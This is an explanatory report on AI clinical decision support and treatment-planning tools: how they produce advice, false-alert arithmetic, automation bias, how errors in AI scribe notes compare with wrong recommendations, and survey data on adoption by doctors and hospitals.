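# AI for clinical decision support and treatment planning: adoption, evidence and safety

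## What decision support and treatment-planning tools do

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a decision about diagnosis, tests or treatment. Examples include a warning that the patient is allergic to the drug on order, a score for the risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and a chatbot's comment on a draft prescription. Treatment-planning AI is the part of the field that proposes a course of treatment, such as a drug, a dose or a radiotherapy plan. *Artificial intelligence-based clinical decision support in modern medical physics* cites an older definition, by Wyatt and Spiegelhalter, under which a system must use at least two items of patient data and produce advice on the particular case. This excludes an electronic drug handbook, which shows every reader the same page. Whether a language model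 meets the definition depends on whether the clinician types a general question or the details of a patient.

This report is about tools that clinicians use. Chatbots that patients consult on their own raise a different problem, because no clinician takes the history or checks the answer. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public. Language models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when given curated text, but in fewer than 34.5% when people described the problem themselves. AI that reads scans has a large literature of its own and is relevant here only for what it shows about how doctors respond to advice. In a mammogram experiment reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, for example, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

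### One visit, from history to note

Suppose a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a fever and pain in her side. Her record lists a penicillin allergy and poor kidney function. While she describes her symptoms, a documentation tool called an ambient scribe may be turning the conversation into a draft note. Another program can check what the clinician has typed so far and flag missing information, such as her blood pressure.

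The clinician orders blood and urine tests, and the ordering system displays a reminder that the laboratory already ran one of them that morning. As results arrive, a predictive model recalculates the chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next few hours and pages the team if it passes a set level. Other software can suggest diagnoses. DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital developed in the 1980s, takes signs, symptoms and laboratory results and returns a ranked list of possible diagnoses. According to the textbook chapter *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2003), it uses crude probabilities that link over 4,500 findings to more than 2,000 diseases. A language model can produce a similar list from the text of the clinical note.

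To treat her, the clinician picks an antibiotic chemically related to penicillin, but a warning halts the order. A calculator then works out a dose of the replacement drug that her kidneys can clear. After the visit, the clinician corrects the scribe's draft and files it.

The textbook chapter distinguishes critiquing systems, which look for errors and omissions in a plan the clinician has already made, from planning systems, which generate the plan. With a planning system, the clinician may see the proposal before forming an independent view.

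A scribe differs from the other tools because it documents what happened without advising on what to do next, though Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020), in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, count automated documentation among the functions of decision support. The tools that do give advice can still depend on the record a scribe helps write. Sutton and colleagues describe an alert meant to ensure that patients who had lost their spleen received the right vaccines. The alert depended on the problem list, but 71% of the patients with the word "splenectomy" somewhere in their record had no such entry on that list, so the alert could not fire for them.

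### How the tools produce advice

The simplest method uses rules that experts write, such as one that triggers a warning when a drug order matches an allergy in the patient's record. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, about a 1970s Stanford program that advised on antibiotics, describes the two main parts of such a system. A knowledge base stores what experts know, mostly as if-then statements, and an inference engine applies those statements to each case.

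*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes how the system at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital matches drug orders to recorded allergies. A definite match means that the drug and the recorded allergen are the same. A probable match means a different drug of the same class, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded morphine allergy. A possible match rests on a looser grouping of substances that might provoke the same reaction. In every case the system halts the order until the prescriber accepts the alert or overrides it and picks a reason. An override is a clinician's decision not to follow an alert or recommendation. In 2023 the system produced 101,492 alerts, of which 9.7% were definite matches. Anyone can inspect a rule and see why it triggered an alert. But a rule covers only the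 situations its writers foresaw, and one written broadly for safety triggers alerts very often.

A predictive model's rules are derived from past records by a statistical procedure, not written by people. The procedure finds which combinations of age, pulse, blood results and other data preceded the event of interest, and gives each a weight. For a new patient, the model outputs a probability, and the hospital chooses the threshold above which it triggers an alert. Developers have to exclude information that would not exist at the moment of decision. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, use the example of antibiotics in a test of sepsis detection. A doctor who has started them already suspects infection, so a model that relies on the antibiotic order adds no new information.

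A model can also learn patterns specific to the hospital that built it, so it needs external validation, a test on patients from a place or period that the builders did not use. A hospital can go further and run a silent trial before clinicians use the tool, measuring its accuracy on live patient data while keeping its output hidden from them. Even after a good result, performance can drift as patients, practice, data or the model itself change.

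Developers train a large language model (LLM) on a very large body of text to predict probable next words, then tune it towards answers that people prefer. Sivanathan and colleagues, several of whom work for the company Atman Labs, argue that neither step teaches a model that missing a catastrophic condition is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. Their argument is about this general training method, and developers can add medical training or instructions that give weight to dangerous diagnoses. Testing is needed to show whether these additions are enough.

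The model receives a prompt that combines instructions with the patient's data or the clinician's question. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the prompt used at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. This prompt contains the details of the visit, facts about the clinics, a summary of the relevant guidelines, and examples of serious and trivial problems. The model returns a colour indicating severity, a reason, and an action to consider. Penda used a general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, without retraining it.

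More elaborate tools use retrieval. The software searches a library of guidelines for passages relevant to the case and adds them to the prompt, so the answer can draw on a current text that the clinician can look up. *Improving Clinical Decision-Making in Treating Airway Diseases With an Expert System* describes one such system, built on Google's free NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user supplies. Retrieval helps only if the search finds the right passage and the answer follows it.

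Language models are attractive for their breadth. *A roadmap for medical large language models* points out that, unlike older rule-based systems, they can work from free text, which contains much of the important information about a patient. But they are also less predictable. McKinney and colleagues warn that the same input can produce different outputs, and that the phrasing of a prompt can change performance. These tools may also lack a numerical threshold to adjust. Penda's team controlled the number of red alerts mainly by rewording the prompt and changing its examples. In early tests, the tool raised so many red alerts over details missing from the patient history that the team settled for a more lenient standard.

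Systems that compute a dose or a plan differ from other decision support tools mainly in their output, since they may use a formula, a set of rules or a learned model. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, report that MYCIN could already adjust doses for weight, height, body surface area and kidney function, and check for contraindications such as pregnancy and liver disease. In radiotherapy, the clinician outlines the tumour and the organs to spare, and planning software searches for beam settings that deliver the prescribed dose to the tumour while keeping the organs below their limits. The clinician can then approve, change or reject the complete plan.

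### Why most alerts can be false

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well an alert separates patients who have an illness from those who don't. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the illness for whom the alert fires, and specificity is the share of patients without the illness for whom it does not fire. A clinician looking at an alert also needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct.

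Take 10,000 patients, 2% of whom are ill, and a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not ill | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

The model catches 160 of the 200 ill patients. But 10% of the 9,800 others also set it off, which makes 980 false alerts, and the PPV is 160 out of 1,140, or 14%. Six alerts in seven are wrong. In general:

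PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

PPV depends heavily on prevalence, the share of patients who are ill. On a ward where 20% of patients are ill, the same model's PPV rises to 67%. Raising the alert threshold also increases PPV, but the model then misses more ill patients. If a stricter threshold gave a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 97%, the model would generate 414 alerts for the 10,000 patients, with a PPV of 29%, and would miss 80 ill patients instead of 40.

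Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly. McKinney and colleagues caution that it is a poor guide when illness is rare. The model in the table is 89.8% accurate, but a program that never alerted would be 98% accurate, because only 2% of the patients have the illness.

Developers often also report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen well one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, a ward cannot use it to work out how many false alarms to expect at the threshold in use. Where clinicians see the probability itself, calibration also matters. About one in five patients given a 20% risk, for example, should turn out to have the condition.

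### How clinicians respond

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention that follows from too many alerts that need no action. A doctor who sees six false alerts for every true one learns to expect false alerts. At the Birmingham hospital, prescribers overrode 98.9% of the allergy alerts. Many of those overrides were probably sound, because in 70% of cases the patient had received the same drug before. But prescribers also overrode 98.5% of the alerts that listed a potentially life-threatening reaction. Masud and colleagues acknowledge that some overrides may have been habitual, and the override rate alone can't show how many were.

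Automation bias, the opposite failing, is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the system did not flag. It contributes to errors of commission, which are harmful or inappropriate actions that a system recommended or a clinician took, and errors of omission, which are needed actions missing from the advice or the care.

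In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) used a simulation to test how correct and incorrect alerts affect prescribing. They gave 120 senior medical students nine cases each, every one with a dangerous prescription hidden in the list of drugs to order. The students missed the danger in 49.1% of cases without alerts and 8.3% with correct alerts. In a third set of cases, where the system flagged a safe drug instead of the dangerous one, they missed the danger 77.8% of the time. They also dropped the safe drug in 64.3% of those cases, against 7.4% without alerts. Lyell and colleagues call this a commission error because the student followed bad advice, even though the result was a drug not given. The students had a reference book on screen and had been warned that alerts were occasionally wrong. Practising doctors might do better, and most real systems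 err less often than one that is wrong in every case of a set, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch a system's mistakes when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when their shift is nearly over. Making a tool more reliable therefore does not by itself solve the problem of missed mistakes. Clinicians who rely on a tool may also lose the ability to work without it, which is known as deskilling.

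### From MYCIN to language models

Computer-based clinical decision support is over fifty years old. *Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems* dates one of the first systems to 1971, a Leeds University program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain. MYCIN followed at Stanford. To evaluate it, Yu and colleagues collected prescriptions for ten difficult meningitis cases from MYCIN, five faculty specialists, three less senior people and the doctors who had treated the patients. Eight outside experts then rated the prescriptions without knowing that one prescriber was a computer. They judged 65% of MYCIN's acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the specialists. The sample was tiny, and the experts disagreed so much that no prescriber scored above 65%, but MYCIN performed comparably to the clinicians in this written test.

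Despite good results on paper, most early systems were never used outside the laboratory, largely because they did not fit the way clinicians worked and demanded extra effort, according to the textbook chapter. The exceptions fit into existing routines. PUFF, which interpreted lung-function tests, went into service at a San Francisco hospital in 1977. HELP, from 1980, was a hospital information system with built-in decision support, so entering a patient's data could trigger an alert. In the United States, tens of billions of dollars in federal stimulus money later spread electronic records through the health system, and alerts spread with them. Machine learning came more slowly. In 2020, Sutton and colleagues wrote that machine-learning systems had yet to be widely implemented. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, general language models soon became candidates for the same work.

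Penda Health went through much of this history in about five years, according to Korom and colleagues, who are from Penda and OpenAI. In 2019–2020 it added decision trees for some common conditions to its electronic record. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%, though Penda was also doing other quality work at the time, and the trees were of little help with other conditions. In February 2024 Penda added a button that sent the visit to a language model for comment. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice. The January 2025 version, which Penda went on to test in its working clinics, runs automatically in the background each time the clinician leaves a key field of the record. It shows a green tick, a yellow bell that the clinician may ignore, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge.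 Penda had first tried running the check when the patient moved on to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to take it back.

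## Why a wrong recommendation differs from a wrong note

An AI scribe and a decision support tool can run on the same language model, and both can add something false or leave out something important. The argument that decision support is more hazardous depends on what the clinician can check an error against and how soon the error affects the patient, not on decision support making more errors.

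### From the error to the patient

Ontario's public purchasing agency and its partners tested 20 AI scribes on simulated visits. Some of the notes included "no masses found" although nobody on the recording had mentioned masses, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*.

Suppose an AI scribe adds "no masses" to the draft note of a man with stomach pain and weight loss, whose doctor ran out of time to examine his abdomen. When she reads the draft, she can remember that she didn't examine it and delete the line. If she misses the error and signs, his treatment that day stays the same because she had already decided on it. The error can harm him only if someone relies on the note afterwards. For example, a colleague who sees him three months later might read "no masses" and put off a scan. Even then, the colleague may examine the abdomen himself, or the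 patient may read his record and object.

Suppose a doctor asks a language model which antibiotic to give a patient with a fever, a penicillin allergy and poor kidney function, and it recommends one that is unsafe for the patient's kidneys. The doctor can catch the error only if she knows the drug's limits or looks them up, and she may have asked the model because she was unsure. Remembering the visit, which can reveal an error in a note, won't help her. A dose calculator or a pharmacist may still stop the order. If neither does, a nurse could give the first dose within the hour, and the harm can start with that dose.

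### How the two errors compare

The biggest difference is what the clinician can check the output against. In interviews for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians described drafts that attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient, or included a conversation about another patient's chemotherapy because a nurse had come into the room. Anyone who was present could spot these mistakes. Others are subtler. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, a physician said that her patient had talked about trying to eat more meat for protein, and the scribe recorded the patient as a vegetarian.

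Clinicians can't catch an error in a note from memory if they never heard the correct information. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated visits that contained 20 interpreter errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other carried 12. Ten of the 20 were errors in interpreting what the patient had said, and the scribes carried over eight and ten of these, respectively. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would remember the interpreter's version, so the mistake in the note would match what she remembered.

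A clinician needs medical knowledge to check a recommendation, and how much she has varies with the case. A kidney specialist reviewing a familiar prescription may catch nearly every error, while a trainee working alone at night may not. A reference source helps only if the clinician consults it and trusts it over the tool. Students in the prescribing simulation by Lyell and colleagues had a reference source on screen and still followed wrong alerts.

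A wrong recommendation usually causes harm sooner than a wrong note and is harder to undo. Nobody can take back a dose, although stopping a drug early often limits the damage. A clinician can correct a note before anyone relies on it, but an unnoticed error can stay in the record for years. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes a case from Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, in which a scan report of "null demyelination" became a record of demyelination, a form of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis. Patients caught errors like this one, but if they hadn't, later clinicians could have read the false diagnosis as established history.

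Omissions are hard to spot in both notes and recommendations. A clinician can check a note against the conversation, but a recommendation that leaves out a dangerous diagnosis can look complete. Omissions are also common. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports average omission rates of 24.5% and 38.5% for two ways of generating stroke advice.

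One fault in a decision support tool can also affect many patients. An outdated guideline in the tool's library, or a badly worded line in its prompt, can produce the same wrong advice for everyone it applies to. Scribe errors more often arise from one conversation, such as a mumbled word or a relative's remark, but scribes have systematic faults too. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that used video as well as sound got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong. Three of those errors involved the same blood-pressure drug, and several others involved products that combine two drugs. However, a single correction can fix a repeated fault for every later patient.

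### Expected harm

A simple formula brings these considerations together:

Expected harm = uses × error rate × share not caught × severity

Severity here means the average harm from an uncaught error. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 notes and 1,000 recommendations, a 2% error rate would produce 20 wrong notes and 20 wrong recommendations. If clinicians caught 90% of the wrong notes but only half of the wrong recommendations, 2 wrong notes and 10 wrong recommendations would remain.

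Under these assumptions, a wrong recommendation is five times as likely to go uncaught as a wrong note. Notes cause more total harm if clinicians use scribes more than five times as often, or if the average note error does more than five times as much damage. The table gives some combinations, counting the harm from the less severe kind of error as 1. All the numbers are assumptions.

| Assumed case | Uncaught note errors | Uncaught wrong recommendations | Harm from notes | Harm from recommendations |
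|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 uses of each, equal severity | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 10,000 notes, 1,000 recommendations, equal severity | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 10,000 notes, 1,000 recommendations, wrong recommendation three times as severe | 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 1,000 uses of each, note error six times as severe | 2 | 10 | 12 | 10 |

If a hospital's scribe runs at every visit and its doctors consult a chatbot only about hard cases, the scribe could plausibly write ten times as many notes as the chatbot makes recommendations. The scribe could then cause more total harm, even though each recommendation is riskier than each note.

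The terms of the formula affect one another. If a vendor halves a scribe's error rate from 2% to 1%, but doctors then check less carefully and miss 20% of errors instead of 10%, they still miss 2 errors per 1,000 notes. Averaging severity can obscure a rare death among many trivial mistakes. The formula also leaves out benefits, so a tool that prevents far more harm than it causes still has a positive harm score.

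Safety engineers use a more formal version of the same idea. Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, adapted a method that scores each type of failure by how often it occurs, how severe it is and how easy it is to detect. Their panel of eight experts defined 14 such types. Reviewers then applied the method to 36 discharge summaries that a language model had written from the records of four Geneva patients. Agreement on severity and detectability was good, but the reviewers were looking for errors, and a busy clinician might miss more of them.

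There is little field data on how often clinicians fail to catch wrong recommendations. Sivanathan and colleagues summarise a study of language-model advice in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. Harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of encounters, and clinicians adopted them fully or partly in 59% of those cases, or about 46 per 1,000 encounters overall. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients, so a high share of adopted errors does not necessarily mean that the errors are severe.

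### How often documentation tools err

The most detailed count of errors in AI-written notes comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They used GPT-4 to write 450 notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, trying 18 set-ups on 25 transcripts each. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They classed a sentence as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and an error as major if it could change diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

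Hallucinations appeared in 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences, and 44% of those were major. The notes wrongly omitted 3.45% of 49,590 transcript sentences, and 16.7% of those omissions were major. These percentages sound small because they are per sentence, and a note has about 29 sentences. There was roughly one major hallucination for every five notes and nearly two major omissions for every three. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan section, which often contains instructions for colleagues or the patient.

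The number of errors depended heavily on the set-up. When the model first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from it, 25 notes contained 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. One of the best set-ups produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes. Asgari and colleagues conclude that careful prompting can bring error rates below those of human note-takers, citing an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. But in their own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe, and the GPT-4 version they tested dates from 2023.

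*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports broadly similar problems from a two-month pilot in clinics at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. Thirty-one volunteer physicians created 7,545 notes with an AI scribe and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 5.3% of the drafts, an error posed a risk of serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain that was not part of the plan. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 would have contained an error that serious. The true figure could be higher, since physicians rating their own visits could report only the errors they noticed.

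The Ontario tests covered more products but in less depth. Twelve of the 20 scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, nine fabricated information, and 17 missed important mental-health details in at least one test. These figures count the products that failed at least once, so they don't give the share of notes with errors. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) criticised the agencies for approving the vendors without adequate evaluation. A provincial minister replied that the errors had occurred in testing, not with real patients, but Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients* reports that about 5,000 Ontario doctors use the scribes. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) notes that the findings apply to tools in use up to summer 2025 and that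 the technology is changing quickly.

In a study by US Veterans Health Administration researchers, described by UW Medicine, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five standardised visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The AI scribes' notes scored as much as 23 points lower on a 50-point quality scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). Some recordings were deliberately difficult, and NEJM Clinician mentions accented speech, background noise and a visit where both people wore masks. The scale also covers organisation and thoroughness, so a low score is not an error rate. The review *For the record* describes other studies in which AI-generated notes scored well on the same kind of scale and reviewers often preferred them.

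*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates in medical summaries. *Beyond human ears* notes that some researchers count only factual inaccuracies, while others include omissions and inconsistencies. The same errors also produce a far lower rate when counted per sentence than per note.

None of these evaluations measured how many errors remained in signed notes, though the hazard argument depends most on that number. The closest evidence is the editing data from Davis, where physicians left 14.9% of 960 drafts unchanged. That doesn't prove they skipped reading those drafts, because 68% of the drafts they rated had no errors to correct. The 90% detection rate in the worked example is therefore an assumption, and the case for notes being safer is weaker if the real rate is much lower.

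### Where the distinction breaks down

A false note can become the input to later advice. In the video-scribe test, a scribe recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies. If a scribe did the same with a penicillin allergy and the entry reached the allergy list, a penicillin order would trigger no warning. Language models can also fail to catch false information. Sivanathan and colleagues cite research in which models built on fabricated clinical details, such as a false laboratory value, in 50% to 82% of cases. On a separate benchmark, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when the question included a plausible falsehood. Models were most susceptible when the falsehood was written in authoritative clinical prose, as signed notes usually are.

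A summary of a long hospital stay is documentation, but a doctor who reads it may be in much the same position as someone reading a recommendation. If she has never met the patient, she can't check the summary from memory. If it leaves out a bleeding episode, she may prescribe a blood thinner without knowing that there was a reason not to. She could search the full record, but the summary is meant to save her that search.

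Scribes can also produce treatment advice without anyone intending it. *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026) reports that scribes in the Ontario tests added referrals for therapy and orders for blood tests that nobody had mentioned. The doctor will probably remember that she never ordered blood tests, but if she thinks they are a good idea and leaves them in, as she may, she has accepted a recommendation. If a vendor deliberately lets a scribe suggest orders, each suggestion needs the same medical judgement as advice from a chatbot.

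Some evidence links AI scribes to different treatment even when they only document visits. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual visits in two Massachusetts hospital systems. Notes from visits with an AI scribe recorded more psychiatric symptoms, but the odds of a referral, new diagnosis or antidepressant prescription were 17% lower than in visits without a scribe during the same period. Visits with a human scribe showed no clear difference. Doctors who choose to use a scribe may differ from those who don't, and the study did not establish whether patients did worse. Even so, the findings are a reason to measure a scribe's effect on treatment as well as the accuracy of its notes.

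Critics of the distinction argue that a tool's risk depends on what it does and where it is used, whatever its maker calls it. Sivanathan and colleagues take this approach when they place medical uses of language models on a spectrum of autonomy, oversight and risk. Wrongly following a decision support reminder about a duplicate blood test may do the patient little harm, while a documentation tool that records chemotherapy doses through an interpreter could make a fatal mistake. A model can also be better at one task than another. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* reviewed 11 dementia studies, in which models received their highest ratings for educating patients and extracting information and their lowest for diagnosis and choice of treatment. None of the studies tested the models prospectively in care.

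Product labels are not always reliable. Futurism calls OpenEvidence an "AI scribe system" but describes doctors' complaints about the conclusions it draws from medical studies, and drawing such conclusions is decision support. Labels still have practical consequences. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that 27 scribes are in use in England's health service and that none is regulated as a medical device.

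The critics are right that a product's name is a poor guide to its risk. The hazard argument holds better for individual outputs than for whole products. In a single AI-drafted note, the doctor can check "pain for three days" against what she heard, but for "start aspirin" she must also decide whether aspirin is right for this patient.

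## How many clinicians and hospitals use these tools

Most surveys of AI in medicine count scribes and advice tools together, so they don't show how many doctors take advice from AI. In early 2026, about four in ten US doctors reported using AI to summarise research and guidelines, and about one in six reported using it to help with diagnosis. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals had predictive models running in their electronic records. Free reference chatbots have spread very fast, sometimes before hospital managers knew about them.

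### The American Medical Association's survey

The most detailed figures on doctors come from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*. The association polled 1,692 US physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026 and asked which of 17 AI applications they currently used in their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered that question, 72% chose at least one application, 19% chose none, and 9% were unsure which applications their practice offered.

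The American Medical Association's headline figure of 81% combines the 72% with the 9%. Its report describes the total as physicians reporting "any awareness or use" of AI, which is an odd label for the 9% who said they were unsure. Its press release went further, stating that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices. Physicians who don't know what their practice offers may be using AI without realizing it, but they did not report using it.

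Reported use rose from 38% in 2023 to 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026, so most of the growth came after 2024. The combined figure also distorts this trend because the 2023 survey had no "unsure" option. It rises from 38% to 66% to 81%, which makes growth appear to slow after 2024.

| Application | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
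| Billing codes, medical charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of a patient's chart | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Assistive diagnosis is clearly decision support. Research summaries are too when the doctor asks about a particular patient, but the survey didn't separate those questions from general reading. The association did not publish the share of doctors who use AI for at least one of these two purposes, but the published percentages imply that it is between 39% and 56%. The category that includes care plans is harder to classify because care plans can propose treatment, but the category also covers progress notes, which only record it.

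Some of the growth may come from changes in the survey. The 2026 list added two applications, chatbots for patients and simulated patients for training. The association also counted partly completed questionnaires, which earlier rounds excluded. The 350 participants with no answer to the use question could affect the result more. If none of them used AI, the share of the whole sample using it would be 57%, not 72%. Even under that extreme assumption, use would have grown since 2024.

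Doctors expected use of these tools to keep growing. Among those who considered assistive diagnosis relevant to their work, 45% expected to have it in their practice by the end of 2026.

### Other surveys of doctors

Company surveys from about the same period give very different totals. Doximity, an online network for US doctors that has its own AI tool, surveyed 3,151 physicians in two rounds between March 2025 and January 2026. It found that 54% used AI in their practice and 37% used it at least daily. Doximity's report highlights a figure of 94%, which also includes doctors who are only interested in using AI. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians' AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* reports a March 2026 survey of 1,165 physicians in seven countries, in which 92% used generative AI in clinical practice. Differences in who answered and what counted as use could explain much of the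 gap between 54% and 92%.

British figures are lower. In June 2025 the Royal College of Physicians emailed 18,808 members and fellows in clinical practice, and 571 answered its question about how often they used AI clinically. Of these, 16% said daily, 15% weekly, 6% monthly, 33% rarely and 30% never. Only about 3% of those emailed answered, so the percentages could be misleading if these doctors differed even moderately from their colleagues. The questionnaire also covered subjects such as obesity and smoking, which makes it less likely that only people with strong views on AI replied.

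The college also asked the doctors which clinical tasks AI supported in their organisations. Of 317 respondents, 42% named interpreting scans or pathology samples, 29% AI scribes and 19% decision support.

Healthcare Management's *Over quarter of GPs use AI* reports that 28% of UK general practitioners (GPs) use AI tools at work, based on a survey of more than 2,100 GPs by the Nuffield Trust and the Royal College of General Practitioners. Of those surveyed, 13% use tools supplied by their practice, 11% use tools they found themselves, and 4% use both. The Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* defines AI broadly enough to include transcription, so many of these GPs may not use any tool that gives clinical advice.

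RTÉ's *Majority of doctors using AI in clinical practice* reports that 58% of 516 physicians surveyed in Ireland had used AI in clinical practice within the past year. The consultancy EY, which ran the survey with the Royal College of Physicians of Ireland, adds that 60% of these users used it at least weekly and more than one in five used it daily. That is about 35% of all the doctors surveyed using it at least weekly and at least 12% using it daily. These shares are close to the 31% and 16% in the British snapshot, although the 58% figure for any use in the past year suggests much wider adoption.

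These surveys covered only doctors, so they can't show how many psychologists or ward nurses use AI. Usage logs from one reference chatbot show that nurse practitioners and physician assistants use it more heavily than doctors do.

### Predictive models in hospitals

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records, up from 66% in 2023. These figures come from the best data on US hospitals, in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). The researchers work for the federal office that oversees health information technology and used an American Hospital Association survey. In 2024, 51% of eligible hospitals responded, and the researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences between these hospitals and those that didn't respond.

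Their definition of predictive AI includes models that predict whether a patient will miss an appointment, so the breakdown by use is more informative than the total. Among hospitals with predictive AI, about 92% used it to predict the course or risks of inpatients' illnesses, and 87% used it to identify high-risk outpatients. Only 45% of them, or roughly a third of all hospitals, used it to recommend treatments, up from 43% a year earlier. Administrative use grew much faster, from 36% to 61% for billing and from 51% to 67% for scheduling.

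A hospital with one model on one ward counts the same in these figures as one with dozens of models. The survey also relies on answers from the person who knows most about the hospital's technology, typically the chief information officer. That person can report that a model is running but may not know whether clinicians look at its scores.

| Hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
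| Fewer than 100 beds | 53% | 59% |
| More than 400 beds | 90% | 96% |
| Rural | 48% | 56% |
| Urban | 77% | 81% |
| Independent | 31% | 37% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 81% | 86% |
| Market-leading record vendor | 87% | 90% |
| Any other record vendor | 48% | 50% |

Independent hospitals were 50 percentage points behind those in larger systems in adopting predictive AI in 2023 and 49 points behind in 2024. The gap between rural and urban hospitals narrowed slightly more, from 29 points to 25. The American Hospital Association warns in *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) that inequities in care may deepen unless hospitals address these differences. Whether patients at independent hospitals are worse off depends on how much the models help, which adoption figures don't measure.

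A hospital's choice of electronic record vendor may affect which AI tools it has as much as its clinicians' preferences do. Four in five hospitals with predictive AI used models from their record vendor. Of these hospitals, 53% had AI that recommended treatments, compared with 16% of hospitals that relied only on other suppliers or their own models. A small hospital may get treatment recommendations because its record system includes them, while a hospital with a different vendor may have no easy way to add them.

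Generative AI was less common in 2024. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of 2,174 hospitals had it in their electronic records and another 24.7% planned to adopt it within a year. The "half" in the headline therefore includes hospitals that only planned to adopt it. Generative AI in electronic records can also be a tool that writes visit notes or drafts replies to patients, so the 31.5% doesn't measure how many hospitals use language models for clinical advice.

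More recent figures are less specific. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* describes a market-research poll of 120 US health systems in which 75% used at least one AI application, for any purpose, in 2026, compared with 59% in 2025. The 2026 questionnaire from the American Hospital Association (2026) again includes questions about AI, so comparable national data should follow.

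### OpenEvidence and other reference chatbots

OpenEvidence is a US chatbot that answers medical questions with links to journal articles and guidelines. Doctors can ask about a drug or enter a patient's symptoms to get possible diagnoses. It is free to verified clinicians, who see advertisements, many from drug companies, while some answers load. *Have a thorny medical question?*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Miami Herald, describes a growing group of competitors. The established reference work UpToDate has added a chatbot, and OpenAI has introduced ChatGPT for Clinicians.

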